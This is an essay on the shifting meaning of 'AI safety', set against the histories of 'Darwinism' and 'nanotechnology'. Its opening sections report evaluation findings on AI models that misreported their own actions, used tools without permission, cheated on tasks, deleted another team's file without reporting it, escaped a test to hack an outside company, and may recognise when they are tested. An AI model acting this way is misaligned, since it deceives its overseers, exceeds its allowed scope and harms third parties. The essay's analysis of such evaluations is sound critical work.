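OpenAI used the safety label against its own product when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

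The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its immediate predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's term for staying within permitted limits is "scope authorization".

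Zeff explains alignment as how well a model "adheres to what humans would like it to do", which is broader than the two faults OpenAI seems to have found. Those faults concern whether the model had a particular user's permission and whether it reported truthfully to that user. They support calling the model less aligned with its operator than the previous one, but they don't show whether it had good values or would help someone make a weapon.

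The case also fits the negative correlations in the 2024 study, since the model became more capable and less honest, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend. If OpenAI had treated capability as a measure of safety, it would have had no reason to stop.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, judged this argument rather than a model. The supporting claims included that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

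Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show if the risk were higher.

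This verdict supports "safe" in the engineer's sense of an acceptably low risk, but not "aligned" in any of its senses. Your house may be safe tonight from a burglar who can't pick locks, but he could still be dishonest and learn to pick them. Similarly, a more capable model with the same motives might be less safe. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out the reason, which matters most for the next model.

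Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's other reviews also separate a conclusion from the evidence for it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of the company's models automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the July models, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A press release could easily call both "low risk" and "no warning sign"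 "safe", though they are different findings.

The third judgement comes from Gray Swan, a security company that launched a public record of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December. One of its 17 benchmarks, for "reward hacking", measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

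OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and the deleted file involves both of the earlier model's faults. To tell how much OpenAI reduced those faults, if at all, we would need both models' scores on the same test.

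The figures support a claim about alignment with the operator, in behaviour but not in motive. They are averages over the scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated once in every 25 attempts in every scenario. A company would much prefer the first model if it could keep its agents away from the one bad scenario.

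Asking whether a model ever cheated, rather than how often, can also make the same kind of behaviour look much worse. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). That headline would include even a model that cheated 0.8 per cent of the time.

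Gray Swan classifies cheating under loss of control, which connects a deleted file with a much larger danger. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the same connection in its headline and quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. Some evidence supports this view. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers.

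On this evidence, a high cheating rate is more alarming than a low one is reassuring. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. It helps that Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. But a model might still recognise that it is being tested, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own report.

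We also can't infer from a low rate of cheating that a model is hard to misuse, which Gray Swan scores separately. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, while an attempt to get round its safeguards against helping with biological weapons had a 6.2 per cent chance of success. To produce a single safety score, someone would have to decide how to weigh different harms, such as deleted files against a useful answer about a virus.

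### If nobody used the word

Vague words, poor measures and misleading claims can all make research look safer than it is, so dropping the word "safety" would solve only part of the problem.

Dropping the word "safety" would help most with vagueness. OpenAI could say that its model misreported its actions more often than the previous one, METR that catastrophe was unlikely because the models were not capable enough, and Gray Swan that an agent cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Readers would then see that these findings answer different questions. The benefit would disappear if everyone began to call their models "trustworthy" instead.

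A new name would not fix poor measures. In the earlier example, the overconfident model would still get the better Brier score, whether people called the result safety, calibration or anything else. Private test items and better-designed scenarios can improve a measure.

Misleading claims would remain too, though companies might gain less from them. A developer could still point to a higher TruthfulQA score and say its model had become more honest, when the model had only become more accurate. A claim can also mislead when the measure is good, for instance if a company advertised a low cheating rate as proof that its model would never help a terrorist.

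An explanation can also be misleading. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from the letter. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted that the company could have handled it better. A misconfiguration may explain how Claude could reach other people's computers, but it doesn't explain why Claude attacked them. The explanation would have been just as incomplete without the word "misaligned".

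## Names set by a theory and names set by institutions

"Darwinism" is named after a man who wrote down what he thought, so a student who is told that it rules out the inheritance of acquired characters can open the last edition of *On the Origin of Species* and find Darwin defending the idea. "AI safety" describes a goal, and anyone may have an opinion about what serves it. The student has no equivalent book to check if a lecturer claims that the field excludes research on biased hiring.

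### What each kind of name resists and invites

People still disagreed about Darwinism even though they had Darwin's texts. Wallace and Romanes both quoted him, from different editions. Desmond and colleagues point out that the *Origin* contains more than one pattern of explanation, so even readers who keep strictly to the science have a choice. A biologist could reasonably give Darwin's name to the explanation based on natural selection or to the one based on common descent. But the texts do rule out some uses of the name. Nobody could credibly call the fixity of species "Darwinism", and when Wallace went beyond Darwin, Romanes could quote Darwin to prove it.

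Naming a theory after a person also has drawbacks. People quarrel over who deserves the credit, as Haeckel did on Lamarck's behalf, and opponents can attack the theory through its founder's character. "AI safety" names a goal, so it has no namesake to discredit, and few people will say they are against safety. This makes the name attractive, and anyone who can describe their work as making AI safer has some claim to it.

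We can still challenge such a claim by asking whether the work makes anyone safer. This is a better question than what Darwin meant, because we answer it by learning about AI rather than about an author. But it excludes only work that makes no one safer, and many disputes over "AI safety" are about work that prevents a harm the objector did not have in mind.

"Alignment" names a relation but doesn't specify whom or what a model should be aligned with.

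### How institutions fix a meaning

No text limits the scope of "AI safety", so institutions do much of the limiting. Legislators do it by writing definitions. A company's lawyers have to use the threshold for catastrophe in California's SB 53, whether or not they find it sensible. Funders do it by deciding who may apply. The National Science Foundation excluded research on attacks from its 2023 programme, so an engineer could still call such research "safety" elsewhere, but not in an application to that programme.

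Employers and testers have a less formal influence. If a company's head of safety spends every week on jailbreaks, colleagues and journalists will start to think safety means stopping jailbreaks. If a large customer requires a minimum safety score before it buys a model, developers will work on whatever the test measures.

An institution can change a name without getting the field to agree. Peter Kyle could rename Britain's institute on a single day, February 14, 2025, because he did not have to persuade anybody that "security" was a better word than "safety". A later minister could reverse his decision just as quickly. Wallace, by contrast, had to persuade other biologists that he was using "Darwinism" correctly, and Romanes was free to refuse, so the narrowing of the word among biologists took decades and was never complete.

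An institution can usually control how a word is used only among people who need something from the institution. A definition in a statute governs how that statute is applied, but researchers can ignore it in conversation. An official change to a definition can therefore appear suddenly in documents but spread slowly everywhere else.

### How "nanotechnology" changed hands

The history of "nanotechnology" is closer to that of "AI safety" than Darwinism's is, because governments spent billions under the name and companies used it to attract investors. The engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word in 1974 for machining surfaces to a precision finer than a nanometre, which is a billionth of a metre. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, gave it a more exciting meaning in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything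 atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought they might end scarcity and repair ageing cells, but that if the copying got out of control, they might consume the living world and leave only a "gray goo" of machines. Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute the same year to tell the public about both possibilities.

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the word's use in the United States from 1986 to 2005. They interviewed 16 people, including officials, scientists and futurists, and read 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 news items from the journal *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 newspaper articles.

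A rival definition of nanotechnology existed as early as October 1987, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for manufacturing and measurement in the range of 0.1 to 100 nanometres. This definition depended only on size and did not require devices that assemble things. Foresight objected to what it called the "broader, British meaning". But the broader meaning fits the word rather well, since "nano" refers to a size and implies nothing about machines that copy themselves.

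American scientists took up the size-based meaning in the 1990s. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that funding for biomedical research was growing quickly while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about the neglected subjects. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its official definition covers the control of matter at "dimensions between approximately 1 and 100 nanometers", where unusual effects make new applications possible. One physicist liked having a subject "so broad that failure is not an option". Public funding grew tenfold in both the United States and the European Union in the five years after the announcement.

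Peterson anticipated this in 1998, when she complained that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding" and expected her side to keep moving to new names. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* lists three of them: molecular nanotechnology, molecular manufacturing and productive nanosystems. Some people worried about extinction moved from "AI safety" to "alignment" or "existential safety" for similar reasons.

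Scientists had used some of Drexler's excitement to win the funding, but his disaster scenarios then became an embarrassment. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. In 2002 Michael Crichton published a best-selling novel about a swarm of escaped nanomachines. A Stanford biophysicist said researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

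The chemist Richard Smalley, who later acknowledged that Drexler had inspired him to enter the field, became Drexler's main public critic within it. He argued that no machine could place single atoms precisely, because its fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. The two men debated in print in December 2003. *Bounding an emerging technology*, a study of their debate, calls deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology a "highly political process" with consequences for funding and legislation.

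Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that specialists had first broadened the word "nanotechnology" to cover any technology with nanoscale features, and that their leaders then tried to narrow it to exclude one area, his own. He had an obvious stake in this account, but Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, found the same order in a study of five communities from the early 1980s to 2005.

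Grodal explains it differently. Futurists and government officials, the communities at the core of the field, at first widened its meaning to attract money and attention. When the money came, entrepreneurs, scientists and service providers claimed to belong, and some of them stretched the meaning further. The core communities then felt that their identity and access to funds were at risk, and tried to impose a narrow definition. So in her account, futurists like Drexler helped start the widening that later hurt them. David Krueger's recollections of AI safety begin with a similar widening.

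### Did the name move the money?

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on December 3, 2003. Its definition of nanotechnology, in *15 USC 7509*, includes no size range. It covers science and technology for manufacturing "at the atomic, molecular, and supramolecular levels", aimed at creating things with fundamentally new molecular organisation. Drexler's machines would fit this definition at least as well as stain-resistant trousers, one of the products that actually resulted.

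Drexler's proposals still got no money. Foresight Institute's *Let the nanotech wars begin* puts the programme at nearly $3.7 billion over four years, with nothing for studying them. Peterson told Nanotechnology Now that "entrenched interests" had deleted a study called for in an earlier version of the bill. Both sources favour Drexler, but Adam Keiper, who was not a nanotechnologist, wrote in The New Atlantis in January 2010 that federal research money had still not gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The government had also not funded the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006. The people who decided what to fund under the statute therefore excluded Drexler, although its wording did not.

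Keiper also thinks that members of Congress had Drexler's machines in mind when they voted for the money. If so, they funded something other than what they intended because the two shared a name. That would be a clearer case of a name affecting funding than anything in the record of AI funding.

The evidence for this is mixed. According to the lobbyist, at least some of the initiative's supporters wanted more money for physics and chemistry from the start and used the word to get it. The physicist Richard Jones replied to Keiper that the story of a hijacked initiative was "hugely misleading at almost every point". *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones 2011) describes older fields, such as microscopy and the chemistry of fine powders, that kept their own aims and leaders and adopted the new name when funding depended on it. Britain had a nanotechnology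 programme by 1988, and Jones told Keiper that the quarrel over Drexler hardly mattered in China, Korea or Japan. Jones admits that he is not neutral, since he worked in the field and advised a funding agency.

IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* asks whether a shortage of money explains the shortage of experiments. The question is fair, since Drexler's admirers included rich technology entrepreneurs who could have paid for some. The word "nanotechnology" probably increased total spending on the physical sciences. It is much less clear that Drexler lost his funding because he lost the word, since officials who regarded his machines as science fiction would presumably have refused to pay for them under any name.

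### Executives who claimed, hedged or avoided the label

Companies also had to decide whether to use the name. For *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms in North America and northern Europe between 2004 and 2006. They also checked each firm's products and technology, and found that only 31 of the 51 firms worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres.

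Just over a third of the executives claimed the nanotechnology label and a quarter rejected it. The rest, almost 40 per cent, hedged, for instance by denying that they ran a nanotechnology company while attending nanotechnology conferences. One of them had "Nano" in her company's name but used the initials with audiences the word might put off. She explained that "nobody gets excited about chemical technology," but she also found that investors who heard "nano" assumed she had nothing to sell yet.

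A firm's technology was a poor guide to whether its executives claimed the label. Of the executives whose firms had the technology, 46 per cent claimed the label, compared with 25 per cent of those whose firms lacked it. Another 46 per cent of those without the technology hedged. Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between technology and labelling, but with only 59 people, their test could easily have missed a moderate one. The gap between 46 and 25 per cent suggests there may have been one.

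The executives' reasons had more to do with money and reputation. Those who thought the word would help them raise funds tended to claim it. One who avoided it still said investors would put money into anything with "nano" in it. Others feared a collapse, and a quarter of the executives used the word "hype". The fear was reasonable, because the name ".com" had gone from an advantage to a handicap when internet shares crashed.

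Ren and colleagues suspected that AI companies use "safety" in a similar way, but they did not compare each company's claims with its work. A similar study of AI companies would need an agreed test of who does safety research, and the field has no equivalent of nanotechnology's 100-nanometre line. Even that line was disputed. One executive said his firm was entirely nanotechnological judging by its materials, but admitted that you couldn't tell from its solar cells.

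### Objections to the contrast

Institutions have shaped Darwin's label as well. Hodgson quotes the Soviet philosophical dictionary of 1940, which defined "social Darwinian" as an "incorrect transference" of the struggle for existence from plants and animals to society and the class struggle. Its compilers credited Darwin with discovering the law and condemned only its transfer. This is close to a thin conception of Darwinism, but a state-backed one. Hodgson adds that the rise of Trofim Lysenko's doctrine, which resembled Lamarck's, had by then made opposition to Darwinism state policy, though the compilers evidently still accepted some of Darwin's work.

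A Soviet philosopher presumably hesitated to use the term in another sense. American readers, who found the same entry translated in the journal *Science and Society*, could ignore it because the definition had official force only in the Soviet Union. So a change in an eponym's meaning can also be official and datable, if an institution has enough power over the people who use the name. The creationist textbook that replaced "evolution" with "Darwinism" in its 1993 edition is a smaller example. A change made by argument alone can also be dated, even if it spreads slowly. Parsons redefined "social Darwinism" in 1932, but the phrase did not become common until after Hofstadter's 1944 book.

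AI safety does have founding texts. Many newcomers read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and many researchers treat *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the start of the technical field. These texts influence what people work on, but a researcher can reject both and still work on AI safety without contradiction, whereas someone who rejected everything Darwin wrote could hardly be called a Darwinist.

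Drexler's experience also suggests that a founding text does little to protect the meaning of a field's name when the field isn't named after its founder. He had popularised the word, written the book and was alive to correct people, but his opponents could still choose another founder. Drexler had cited a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman to give his ideas more authority, and Clinton cited Feynman too when he announced the initiative. Jones notes that the lecture had little immediate effect and that people decided later that it was important. Histories of AI safety likewise begin with Wiener, Yudkowsky or Amodei, depending on what the historian thinks the field is for.

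The two kinds of name therefore do differ, but less than it first seems. A label that includes a person's name gives critics something to quote, but whether that helps them depends on who controls the money, the jobs and the law. In Darwin's case, no single institution controlled these everywhere.

### Which lessons carry over

The warning against reading a word's current meaning into older documents also applies to names set by institutions, and it matters more where officials can change a word's meaning in a day. "Nanotechnology" refers to different things in Foresight's 1987 newsletter and in a 2001 federal budget, and a graph of spending or publications under that name would hide the change.

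Romanes's distinction between who owns a word and who is right also applies here. By Drexler's own summary, the National Research Council found in 2006 that his analysis rested on accepted science but that only experiments could answer the critical questions. Losing the word "nanotechnology" did not make his machines any less feasible. Likewise, a government doesn't make an AI system less likely to escape human control by removing "safety" from an institute's name.

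Gould's remedy of restricting "Darwinism" to Darwin's theory would not work for "AI safety", because no scientific core remains once the values are removed. To call a system safe is to judge that its risks are acceptable. Desmond and colleagues take the word "thick" from ethics, where philosophers use it for concepts that both describe and evaluate. "Safe" is plainly such a concept, though it is debatable whether "Darwinism" is.

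AI researchers also can't count on having as much time as biologists had. Biologists argued about "Darwinism" for eighty years before the modern synthesis. Romanes, who disliked Wallace's usage, could answer it in a magazine a few months later and lose nothing by the delay. A researcher who dislikes a proposed legal definition of AI safety needs to object before legislators vote on it.
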